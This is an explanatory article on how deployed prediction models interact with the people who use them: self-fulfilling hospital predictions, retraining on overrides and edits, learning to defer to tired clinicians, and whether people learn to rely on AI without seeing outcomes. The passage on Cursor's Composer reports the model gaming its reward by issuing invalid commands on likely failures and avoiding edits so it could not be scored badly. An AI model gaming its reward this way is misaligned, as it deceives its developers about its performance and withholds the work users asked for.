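Because the model puts patients into only two groups, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors it placed in the better group and the share of deaths it placed in the worse one. With everyone treated, that is (70/120 + 50/80)/2, or 0.60. After the change, it is (70/100 + 70/100)/2, or 0.70, so the model ranks patients better than before even though 20 more of them have died.

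The model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30% survived. This miscalibration shows that something has changed, but if the hospital responds by retraining, the new model will correctly predict 30%, and the warning will disappear while the harm continues. The new records also contain nobody with a fast-growing tumour who received radiotherapy, so they can't show that the treatment works.

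Good calibration after deployment isn't reassuring either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that, in simple cases like this one, a calibrated model stays calibrated in use only if it changes nobody's treatment, or changes treatment only for people whose outcome doesn't depend on it. A model that stays calibrated in use therefore doesn't help decide whom to treat.

A helpful model can look worse for the same reason. Take 100 patients with a 40% risk of a heart attack and 100 with a 10% risk. If doctors give the first group a drug that cuts their risk to 15%, heart attacks fall from 50 to 25, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.56. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might withdraw it.

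Retraining could undo the benefit as well. A new model would predict a 15% risk for the first group, without accounting for the drug. If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 20%, they will stop treating this group and its risk will return to 40%. The next model will predict 40%, and treatment will start again. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) describes the underlying problem: when a score already prompts interventions, replacing it with an updated one leads to miscalibrated predictions.

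The predictions in this example alternate forever, but repeated retraining can also settle. Valdrighi and colleagues restate a condition for this from the original work on performative prediction by Perdomo and colleagues. If two models are each retrained on the data they produce, the distance between them is multiplied by at most εβ/γ. Here ε measures how strongly the population responds to a change in the model, β measures how strongly training responds to a change in the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the model moves away from its best fit. If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining converges on a model that is the best fit to the data its own use produces. The heart-attack example doesn't meet the condition, because a tiny change in a prediction near 20% can switch treatment on or off for 100 people.

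Retraining can converge on a bad result. In the radiotherapy example, a model that predicts 70% and 30% survival is already stable, since retraining would give the same predictions. Selective labels can make matters worse, because retraining only on accepted cases may lead to a model far from the stable one.

### Error growth in hospital models

A false alarm can bring about the outcome it predicted, as when a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and doctors withdraw life support because of it. *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022) uses the term *error amplification* for cases where retraining then reinforces such errors.

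Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die even with full treatment. The model flags 70 of them, along with 90 patients who would survive with treatment. Doctors withdraw treatment from everyone flagged, and all 160 patients die. The model was right about only 70 of them, but all its warnings appear correct, and retraining will teach it to flag more people like the other 90.

Adam and colleagues simulated this with intensive-care data from about 31,000 patients, updating the models every year until 2019. Under the worst-case assumption that every false alarm was recorded as a death, the models deteriorated as the updates accumulated. More flexible models deteriorated faster when false alarms were common, because they fitted the false records more closely.

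Overrides reduced the damage. When simulated doctors kept half the false alarms from becoming recorded deaths by overriding them, the model deteriorated less than one that made half as many false alarms, all of which became recorded deaths. A stricter threshold for warnings removes only the borderline false alarms and leaves the ones the model is most confident about. The simulated doctors caught errors at random, so they also corrected some of the confident ones, though real doctors may find those the hardest to reject.

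The threshold still mattered. The one with the best initial score on a common measure gave false alarms for 19% of the patients who would have survived. One with a slightly lower score cut this to 9%, and the model performed better in the long run. On a separate dataset on people's incomes, frequent updates did extra harm only if developers discarded the old records. Standard methods for finding mislabelled cases worked poorly because these errors follow a pattern that the model has already learned.

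Successful warnings distort the records in the opposite direction, by preventing the predicted outcomes. They can also affect other models. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports a study of how using predictive models affects the later performance of those models and of others in the same hospital. The study found that changing care in response to predictions can alter the assumptions behind the models, often for the worse.

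Since October 2020, CHARTwatch has predicted which patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto will deteriorate. For *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment* (2025), Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians and reviewed patients' charts for 100 consecutive alerts to help decide whether to retrain the model. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and whether they agreed was associated with what they did next. The researchers used these findings to estimate the effect of retraining, but did not deploy a retrained model.

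They estimated that each retraining would lower the AUC by less than 2%, but that the losses would add up. In the scenario closest to what they observed, an alert had about a 10% chance of saving the patient. Colacci and colleagues found that it may help to leave out patients who had an alert but didn't deteriorate, since the alert may have saved them. But this would also remove genuine false alarms, which the model needs in order to learn when not to raise an alert.

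## How can overrides and outcomes be returned to a model in use?

Before developers retrain a model on people's responses to its output, they have to work out what those responses mean. An edit may correct an error, reflect a personal preference or introduce a mistake. A person may accept an output because they agree with it or because they didn't check it.

Suppose a model drafts 1,000 case summaries for social workers, and 900 are accurate. The social workers read 400 of the drafts carefully, including 40 of the 100 inaccurate ones, and correct all 40. They also reword 60 accurate drafts because they prefer a different style.

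| | Accurate draft | Inaccurate draft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Edited | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The accepted drafts are accurate 93% of the time, which is hardly better than the 90% for all drafts. A developer who counted every edit as an error would get the correct total of 100, but 60 of those edits would be to accurate drafts, and the developer would miss 60 real errors in the accepted drafts. Asking people why they made each edit would help identify the accurate drafts they changed, but not the errors they didn't notice.

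### Three ways to learn from an edit

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of training a language model on records of how people edited its drafts. Each record contains a request, the model's draft and the edited version.

The simplest method is to train the model to imitate the edited text. Training raises the average of log π(y′|x), where π(y′|x) is the probability that the model gives to the edited text y′ for the input x.

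Another is to treat the edit as a preference for y′ over y. Training then raises the average of:

log σ(β × [log(π(y′|x)/π₀(y′|x)) − log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))])

Here π₀ is the original model, σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a setting that affects how far the new model moves from the original. The score goes up when the probability of the edited text relative to the draft is higher under the new model than under the original.

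The last method uses the size of the edit as a penalty. Developers count the insertions, deletions and substitutions, train a second model to predict that count for any draft, and then train the first model to write drafts with a low predicted count.

Suppose a user cuts a 200-word email to 150 words but would have preferred 80. A model that learns to imitate the edit will write emails of about 150 words. One that learns the user's preference for the edited version will tend to write shorter emails, and may get closer to 80 words or cut too much. One that learns from the amount of editing will learn that the 200-word draft needed a lot of changes, but it will need other examples to learn that length was the problem.

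To compare the methods mathematically, Misra and colleagues assume that people are more likely to turn a worse draft into a better one than the reverse. This excludes people like the doctors at clinic B in the earlier example, whose changes made matters worse overall. They also assume that, whatever the draft, there is at least a probability γ that the user will turn it into the best possible version. It follows that:

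gap after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × gap before editing

The gap measures how far the likely texts are from the ideal ones. If γ is 0.8, at most 20% of the gap remains after editing, so imitation works well. If γ is 0.1, up to 90% may remain, and a model that imitates the edits will reproduce it. Learning preferences avoids this limit but needs records that cover the kinds of drafts the new model might write. Learning from cost needs the fewest records when the cost follows a simple pattern and the original model already produces some nearly ideal drafts.

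The researchers tested the first two methods on summaries and emails, using another language model as the user. "Thorough" users edited each draft to satisfy all their hidden preferences, while "partial" users edited for only some. After training, every model wrote for thorough users. The scores are the average amount of editing relative to draft length, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
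|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choose among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation helped much more with summaries when the training edits were thorough. Learning from preferences did worse than no training in one case, and models trained this way tended to repeat themselves until the researchers trimmed their output. The method in the last row keeps several trained models and mostly uses the one that has needed the least editing, while occasionally trying the others. Neither this method nor training on imitation and preferences together was ever far behind the best method. Misra and colleagues did not test learning from cost, because it was hard to implement.

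All these scores improve when users edit less. A user who stopped reading the drafts would make no edits, so every draft would get a perfect score.

### Choosing which cases to review

A careful second reading would find some of the errors that people accept, but it takes time. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, study how to choose which responses to review. An editor, who may be a human expert or a stronger AI system, checks a response and either confirms or changes it. The goal is for the editor to skip as few responses that need an edit as possible, without exceeding a budget or spending too many reviews on responses that are already fine.

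They proved that the best policy has a simple form:

review if chance of an edit > α + β × cost of the review

Suppose α is 20% and β is two percentage points per minute. A model has produced 100 drafts of each of four kinds:

| Kind of draft | Chance of an edit | Minutes to review | Threshold | Result for 100 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, routine | 10% | 2 | 24% | Skip, missing 10 edits |
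| Short, unusual | 30% | 2 | 24% | Review, finding 30 edits |
| Long, routine | 45% | 15 | 50% | Skip, missing 45 edits |
| Long, unusual | 60% | 15 | 50% | Review, finding 60 edits |

The editor skips the long routine drafts even though they are more likely to need an edit than the short unusual ones. Reviewing the long drafts would take 25 hours and lead to 45 edits, while reviewing the short ones leads to 30 edits in under three and a half hours. This rule gives every edit equal weight, but a hospital would want correcting a wrong dose to count for more than fixing a clumsy sentence.

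In practice nobody knows the chance of an edit beforehand, so the researchers' method estimates it from earlier reviews. It also raises α when too many reviewed responses turn out to be fine, and raises β as far as needed to stay within the budget. Mirrokni and colleagues proved that over T batches, the average share of unnecessary reviews exceeds the chosen limit by at most (1 + γ)/(γT), where γ now sets how quickly α changes. With their settings of γ = 0.1 and T = 250, the bound is 4.4 percentage points.

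There is no such guarantee for missed edits, because nobody sees them while the system is in use. The researchers could count them only because they tested the method on questions with known answers. With at most five reviews for every ten responses, the method missed fewer edits than a large language model that chose the cases directly. The researchers did not test whether training on the corrections would improve the model.

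Mistakes in the estimate can also go unnoticed. If early reviews suggest that short routine drafts are nearly always fine, the editor will stop seeing them, so a new fault in them won't lead to any edits. Reviewing a few skipped drafts at random would guard against this. In the example, 55 of the 200 skipped drafts need an edit, so a random 20 would probably include five or six of those. Such a review takes only the editor's time, whereas a bank risks money when it lends at random to learn about the people it refuses.

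A review can improve a model's later predictions as well as correct the current one. In *Online Decision Mediation* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023), a system receives a junior doctor's diagnosis and can accept it, replace it with its own or refer the case to a senior doctor. It learns the right answer only if it refers the case. A referral that isn't worth the senior doctor's time for today's patient alone may still be worthwhile because the answer will improve later diagnoses. The method treats the senior doctor's answer as correct, so the model would also learn that doctor's mistakes.

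### Learning from the choices people made

An outcome is better evidence than an edit, but it usually shows only the result of the option someone chose. Researchers call this *bandit feedback*, after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler who plays one machine doesn't learn what the others would have paid.

Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2021), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback*, use such records to train a model that chooses actions, together with a rule that sends each case to either the model or a person. To estimate how well a new policy would do, they reweight the recorded outcomes:

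value of the new policy = average of [outcome × new policy's chance of the action taken / people's chance of taking it]

For example, suppose doctors give 80 of 100 similar patients drug A, and 40 of them recover. They give the other 20 drug B, and 14 recover. To evaluate a policy of always giving drug B, we give the patients who took A a weight of 0 and those who took B a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. The estimated recovery rate is 14 × 5/100, or 70%, compared with 54% under the doctors' own choices.

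As with the refused loan applicants, reweighting gives a wrong estimate if the decisions relied on private information. If doctors saved drug B for patients who looked stronger in person, 70% is too high. Gao and colleagues therefore assume the person has no private information, although such information is one of the main reasons for involving a person. They also assume outcomes arrive immediately.

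One test used a text-classification task that five online workers had labelled. The algorithm alone was right about 77% of the time, and a worker chosen at random about 83%. A system that could also choose which worker to ask reached about 90%. It never chose the weakest worker, who was right only 64% of the time. But the best worker was right 93% of the time, so sending everything to that worker would probably have been better, if one person could handle it all.

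*Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) also assigns each case to either a person or an algorithm. Neither paper's method covers assistance.

### When the person is learning too

When a machine assists a person in making decisions, both have to learn. *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* models this as a game between two players with the same goal. In each round, the machine makes a recommendation, the person acts, and both players see the result.

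The machine has N₁ possible rules for making recommendations, and the person has N₂ possible rules for acting on them. Their *regret* is how much worse they do over T cases than they would have done with the best pair of rules from the start. If the players had the same information and knew each other's rules, they could keep their expected regret to at most:

√(2TK ln(N₁N₂))

K is the number of possible actions. With 10,000 cases, two actions, and 100 rules each for the person and the machine, the limit is about 607 lost successes. If the machine had 10,000 rules instead of 100, the limit would rise only to about 743, because each result provides evidence about many rules at once.

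With private information, however, the worst-case regret is at least a constant times √(TN₁), even if the person always uses the same rule. Multiplying the number of rules the machine has by 100 multiplies this minimum by ten. The same is true if neither player knows how the other would have behaved in different circumstances, which the paper calls opacity. For example, when a doctor ignores an alert, the developers may find out what happened to the patient, but they have to try a different alert to find out how the doctor would have responded to it.

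This favours a modest approach in which developers train a few candidate models on old records and test each with doctors. The paper shows that letting the person choose which of the machine's rules to use is close to the best possible strategy in the worst case. Learning is easier if one model is better however people use it, as happens when people's habits are fixed. But the theory assumes that both players see every result and reason perfectly. The paper also notes that experimenting on patients during ordinary care is often impossible, so developers may have to do it in controlled studies.

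### People who tire during the day

A person's accuracy can change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. The share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A developer who gave every override equal weight would mix decisions of quite different quality.

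Most deferral methods assume that the person's accuracy on each kind of case never changes. Mou and colleagues' system also considers how far into a session the person is and whether their recent answers were right. They tested it on photographs, using simulated people whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real annotators. The system was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a standard deferral method.

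Most of the improvement came from learning the usual pattern of fatigue. Withholding the results of recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points, though the results mattered somewhat more when a person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. This is encouraging for hospitals, which rarely find out on the same day whether a radiologist was right but could learn a daily pattern from old records. In a test on chest X-rays, the average AUC rose from 0.79 to 0.84, but the researchers had exaggerated the simulated radiologists' fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

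The system gets a person's results only on the cases it defers to them, so it may not detect when their performance recovers. If it stops sending cases to a tired radiologist at 11 o'clock, it has no new data on how well the radiologist is doing after lunch. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring a case now and then to check.

Deferring a case to a person also adds to their fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by tracking how many cases the person has already handled. The simulated people in the paper improve as they warm up and then get worse as they tire.

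Suppose a hospital has 50 easy scans in the morning and 50 hard ones in the afternoon. The doctor starts to tire after 50 scans.

| | Model | Fresh doctor | Tired doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy scans | 84% right | 96% right | – |
| Hard scans | 60% right | 90% right | 66% right |

If each scan goes to whoever is more accurate at that moment, the doctor reads all 100 and gets 48 + 33 = 81 right. If the model takes the easy scans, the doctor is still fresh for the hard ones, and 42 + 45 = 87 decisions are right. But this works only if the model can decide some cases alone. Where a doctor must read every scan, a hospital could use the same information to plan breaks.

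### A model that learns within hours

At least one company uses programmers' decisions to accept or reject its model's suggestions to retrain the model almost immediately. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature predicts the programmer's next change and makes it if the programmer presses the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

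They explain the training with a simplified reward. The model gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 if it shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Cursor's model gains reward on average by showing a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Training makes behaviour more likely if it earned a high reward and less likely if it earned a low one. Each training step needs data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next step. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes one and a half to two hours.

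The company released the resulting model in September 2025, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the gain is mostly that they see fewer unwanted ones.

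Even this signal is ambiguous. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of the same process, which records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, even if the programmer only stopped to answer the phone.

Cursor later used a similar method for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can test and release a new version as often as every five hours. One of its measures is whether the model's edits stay in the code, which is closer to an outcome than a keypress is. In a comparison involving users, that measure rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

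The model also learned to exploit gaps in the scoring. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Both behaviors avoided a bad score by leaving nothing to score, much as a loan officer can avoid a recorded default by refusing a loan. Cursor started counting invalid commands as failures and changed the reward to stop the decline in editing.

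### What courts and clinics lack

Cursor's results are fast and plentiful, and its mistakes are cheap. The studies described earlier show how different courts and clinics are:

| | Code completion | Breast screening | Bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a result | Seconds | Two to three years for rejected alerts | Two years for rearrests in the Utah study |
| Number of cases | Over 400 million requests a day | About 460,000 women in the German study | 1,891 in the Dane County analysis |
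| Harm from a bad experiment | An unwanted suggestion | A missed cancer or needless tests | Needless jail or a new crime |

A single response provides little information, so comparing two versions of a model takes many responses. Reliably distinguishing a 30% success rate from a 31% one takes about 33,000 cases for each version. Cursor receives enough requests for that comparison in about 15 seconds, though it shows suggestions for only some of them. The Dane County analysis had far too few cases to detect such a small difference.

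Acceptance is also a better measure of success in programming. A suggestion that the programmer doesn't want has largely failed, whatever its other merits. But a cancer alert can be right even if the radiologist rejects it. A model that learned from the alerts radiologists rejected in the German study would raise fewer of the same kind, including any that had correctly pointed to a cancer. The hospital would see its acceptance rate go up. (A medical device would also need its regulator's permission for frequent retraining.)

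Some work outside programming is better suited to returning overrides and outcomes to a model. In sales forecasting, a company can quickly score both the software's and the planner's forecasts for every product. Clinics could also learn quickly from doctors' corrections to drafted notes. Those corrections would help a model write notes that doctors leave unchanged, but the clinic would still need later diagnoses to find out which cancers both the doctors and the model had missed.

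## Can people learn when to rely on a model if they never see the outcomes?

People learn little about when to rely on a model unless somebody tells them which of its answers were right. In recent experiments, people who never saw the right answers followed an assistant that had been wrong every time about as readily as one that had been right every time. They can use other clues, such as how often the model's answers match their own or how confident it is, but these are reliable only under conditions that people can't check without seeing the outcomes.

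### Relying too often, or in the wrong cases

Researchers often call reliance appropriate if a person accepts the model's right answers and rejects its wrong ones. This standard uses hindsight, so it counts a sensible choice as a mistake if it turns out badly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows how often the person and the model are right in each kind of case.

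A person's *reliance level* is the share of disagreements with the model in which they adopt its answer. Cases where they agreed with the model from the start don't count, because nobody can tell whose judgement they followed.

Suppose a loan officer and a model disagree about 100 applicants. The model is right about 40 of the 50 with complete records, and about 20 of the 50 with gaps in their records. Each case has only two possible answers, so the officer's first judgement is right whenever the model is wrong. Always following the model would give 60 right decisions, and never following it would give 40. The ideal decision-maker follows it only for the complete records and gets 40 + 30 = 70 right, with a reliance level of 50%.

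Three officers might use the same model like this:

| | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the model in | 50 cases, chosen at random | All 50 complete records and 30 of the others | 80 cases, chosen at random |
| Right decisions | 50 | 64 | 56 |
| Most possible at that reliance level | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Lost by following too often | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Lost by following in the wrong cases | 20 | 0 | 8 |

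Guo and colleagues call the first kind of loss *reliance loss* and the second *discrimination loss*. If R is the ideal decision-maker's score, Rᵐ the best score possible at the person's reliance level, and B the person's actual score, then:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

Δ is the ideal decision-maker's gain over always using the better single source. In the example, Δ is 70 − 60 = 10. Officer A has a reliance loss of 0 and a discrimination loss of 2. Reliance is perfectly calibrated when both losses are zero.

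Officer A follows the model exactly as often as the ideal decision-maker does, but makes the most mistakes. If A can't learn to tell the two groups of applicants apart, A would do better to follow the model every time and get 60 right. A could learn this from the model's overall accuracy in past disagreements, but would need separate results for each group to learn to tell them apart.

Separating how often people rely on a model from when they rely on it changes how some earlier experiments look. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with an AI system's help, and the researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the system too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions,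 so urging those people to be more sceptical in general would have done little good.

In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI system was so much better at this that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from the people's judgements, so it was unreasonable to expect the participants to do better than the system.

These losses are hard to measure when every case is different, as with medical files and essays. Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has already seen how each case turned out exaggerates how much they could have achieved. Guo and colleagues checked their conclusions by grouping similar cases. Researchers still need the outcomes to calculate the losses, as does the officer to reduce them.

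### The same advice, with and without results

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when people don't see the outcomes. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of these with an adviser, usually a large language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

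On the first four questions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Only some participants saw the right answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the assistant always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many people switched to its answer.

| Experiment | People | Saw the right answers? | Switched, if it had always been right | Switched, if right half the time | Switched, if always wrong |
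|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | 106 students | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | 97 students | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | 140 online adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

(Experiment 3 had 420 participants, but the rest saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation. Experiment 4 had 386, of whom 263 made decisions and the others acted as advisers.)

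The third experiment is the strongest test because the researchers randomly chose who would see the right answers. Its final question was also harder. The first two experiments ended with a question the participant had been unsure about, but the third ended with the one the participant had been most confidently right about, so the assistant's advice was wrong whatever its record. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance.

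With feedback, people learned to distrust the bad assistant and trust the good one, but trusting the good one made them more likely to accept its mistake. Of the people who had seen its perfect record, 67% gave up a right answer because of its wrong advice, compared with 38% of people who had received equally good advice without seeing the results. In Guo and colleagues' terms, feedback taught people how much to rely on the assistant overall, but not how to recognise the answer it got wrong.

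The one-line hints were closer to a score on a screen, since they gave an answer without an argument. People followed them less often, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

People without feedback noticed some of the bad advice. On the earlier questions in the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. Yet those who had been given only false answers were no harder to persuade afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

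People's actions also didn't always match what they said about the assistant. In the first experiment, 61% of those who had seen it get all four previous answers wrong still switched to its answer on the fifth question. Afterwards, that group rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7 on average.

Trust also started high. In the fourth experiment, 83% of people accepted the language model's answer the first time it disagreed with them, before it had any record. After four right answers, 90% did, though that rise could be chance. After two right and two wrong, 55% did. Feedback seems to have worked mainly by reducing people's initial trust. Acceptance of human advisers, who argued less persuasively, started at 50%, and a perfect record barely raised it.

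Participants had only five conversations, all in one session, and were not paid for accuracy. Everyone in the groups without feedback was a student at one American university. The assistant also misled people on purpose, with fluent arguments, whereas a risk score's errors are accidental and come without arguments. A radiologist who works with the same system for years and hears about some of the missed cancers falls somewhere between the conditions with and without feedback.

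### Judging a model by whether it agrees

Earlier experiments found that people could learn something about an adviser without feedback. Jones and colleagues describe one by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in which people estimated the dates of historical events. Even without being told the right answer, people can tell that an adviser who dates the signing of the US constitution to 1450 isn't worth following. In another experiment, by Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), people came to trust advisers who confidently agreed with them.

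Agreement is a reasonable clue if the person is usually right and the two make unrelated errors. If the person is right with probability p and the model with probability q, then on yes-or-no questions:

chance of agreeing = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

A doctor who is right 80% of the time will agree with a model that is right 90% of the time in 74% of cases, and with a model that is right 60% of the time in 56% of cases. The doctor could therefore tell which model is better without ever learning the correct diagnoses. But a doctor who is right only half the time would agree with every model in 50% of cases, however good the model is.

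The clue fails when the two share their errors. Compare two models on 100 patients, 80 of whom the doctor diagnoses correctly:

| | Model with separate errors | Model with the doctor's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 80 |
| Only the model right | 18 | 0 |
| Only the doctor right | 8 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 20 |
| Agreement | 74% | 100% |
| Model's accuracy | 90% | 80% |

A doctor who judged the models by agreement would prefer the second, which can't correct any of the doctor's mistakes. The first could correct 18, but its predictions differ from the doctor's in 26 cases, and without outcomes each difference looks like a possible model error. The doctor and the model are likely to make the same errors when both rely on the same X-ray, and even more likely to when the model was trained on doctors' decisions.

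Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this clue. They chose the first four questions so that each participant had been confidently wrong about two of them, and the assistant agreed with the participant on two of the four, regardless of how accurate it was. Experienced staff are probably right more often than that when they feel sure, so they may learn more from agreement than these participants could, as long as the model doesn't tend to make the same mistakes they do.

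An organisation that has measured a model's accuracy can also tell its staff what it is. Jones and colleagues cite several experiments, including Lu and Yin (2021), in which people relied more on systems that researchers described as more accurate. In Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the hotel-review study, people who saw the system's accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it than people who saw a map of the words behind its prediction. Someone still has to collect the outcomes, but that need not be the person making the decisions.

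### What a displayed confidence can replace

A calibrated confidence beside each prediction is more informative than a single accuracy figure. When the model is 90% sure, the decision-maker knows without seeing any outcomes that it is right in 90% of such cases. But they can't learn from the confidence how often they would be right in the same cases, or how their private information changes the chances, as it did in the earlier hotline example.

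A rational person who places more trust in a model's more confident predictions may never reach the best decisions, even if the model's confidence is calibrated. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, summarise an earlier proof of this by two of them.

For example, suppose a doctor and a model assess the same 200 patients for an infection. The model gives 100 of them a 40% chance of having it and the other 100 a 60% chance, and both figures are correct on average. The doctor has also examined the patients, and suspects an infection in half of each group.

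| Patients who have the infection | Model gives 40% | Model gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor is suspicious | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Doctor is not suspicious | 5 of 50 (10%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |

Perhaps many patients in the top right-hand group have a harmless condition that looks alarming both in the records and in person. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the doctor should treat patients who look suspicious when the model gives 40% but not when it gives 60%. If the doctor also makes the right choices for the other patients, 150 of the 200 decisions will be correct. A doctor whose willingness to treat never falls as the model's probability rises can get at most 140 right. The screen doesn't show this problem, so the doctor could discover it only by learning which patients had the infection.

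Corvelo Benz and colleagues study a condition called *alignment*, which rules such cases out. If h is the person's own confidence that the answer is yes and b is the model's, then whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′:

P(yes, given h and b) ≤ P(yes, given h′ and b′)

If the person and the model are both at least as confident of a yes in one case as in another, a yes must be at least as likely in that case. The suspicious patients in the table break this rule, because their risk falls from 70% to 40% as the model's confidence rises.

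Alignment also leaves people less to learn, because they need only one cutoff for the model's confidence at each level of their own. If they have four levels and the model has ten, they learn four cutoffs instead of 40 separate choices. For a person with H confidence levels and a model with B, the worst-case regret over T cases (the shortfall from the best decisions) grows at least in proportion to √(HBT) without alignment. With perfect alignment, a simple learning method keeps it to around √(HT log T). Raising the model's number of levels from 10 to 1,000 multiplies the first quantity by ten and leaves the second unchanged.

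The researchers tested this on records from two studies, one of 703 people playing a card game and one of 471 people doing four tasks, such as dating paintings and spotting sarcasm. Alignment wasn't perfect in any of them. Even so, in seven of eight comparisons, learning methods that assumed a simple cutoff did better than one that didn't. The exception was guessing people's incomes from census data, where the chance of a yes didn't rise steadily with the model's confidence.

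The learners in these tests were algorithms using people's recorded confidence, so the results don't show that people learn the same way. Each algorithm also received the outcome of every case, whatever it had decided. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave to future work cases where the decision determines whether the outcome is seen, as when a bank sees repayments only on the loans it grants.

Developers can adjust a model to bring it closer to alignment, but only if they have records of people's confidence and of the outcomes. They could get these from a separate study, so that people who never see results would not have to do the learning themselves. The adjustment would hold only while the staff and the model stayed similar to those in the study.

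Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou took a more radical approach in *Uncalibrated models can improve human-AI collaboration* (2022), deliberately distorting the confidence that people see. This might help when people give the model's evidence too little weight. Suppose an undecided doctor gives it only half the weight it deserves, a milder version of the mistake the radiologists made with chest X-rays. If the model's confidence is 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, the doctor moves only to odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. If the screen showed 94% instead, or odds of 16 to 1, the doctor would arrive at 4 to 1, the correct 80%.

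A colleague who took the 94% at face value would expect six errors in 100 such cases but get 20. The first doctor would have the same problem after learning to give the model full weight. Distortion corrects one habit in one group of people, and someone has to measure that habit first. It also removes the main benefit of calibrated confidence, which is that people can take the number literally without seeing any outcomes.

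### Scores with no right answer to check

The admissions officers who saw scores from one of two randomly chosen models had no outcomes to learn from either, because nobody can say which applicants a university should have admitted. The models used the university's past decisions to predict whether it would admit an applicant, so an officer who agreed with a score was mostly agreeing with colleagues from earlier years.

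Applicants with higher scores were much more likely to get in, but that alone doesn't show that officers relied heavily on the scores. The random choice of model allowed a better test. Lee and colleagues found that among the 14,305 applicants whom the models scored differently, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33.

That effect is small and could be zero. But the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, and the usual margin of error runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, so the experiment can't rule out an increase of as much as a quarter in an applicant's chances. Larger gaps between the two scores didn't produce steadily larger effects. When the second model gave the higher score, a four-point gap on the ten-point scale appeared to raise admissions by 3.7 percentage points and a five-point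 gap appeared to lower them by 4.7, though these swings are probably due to chance.
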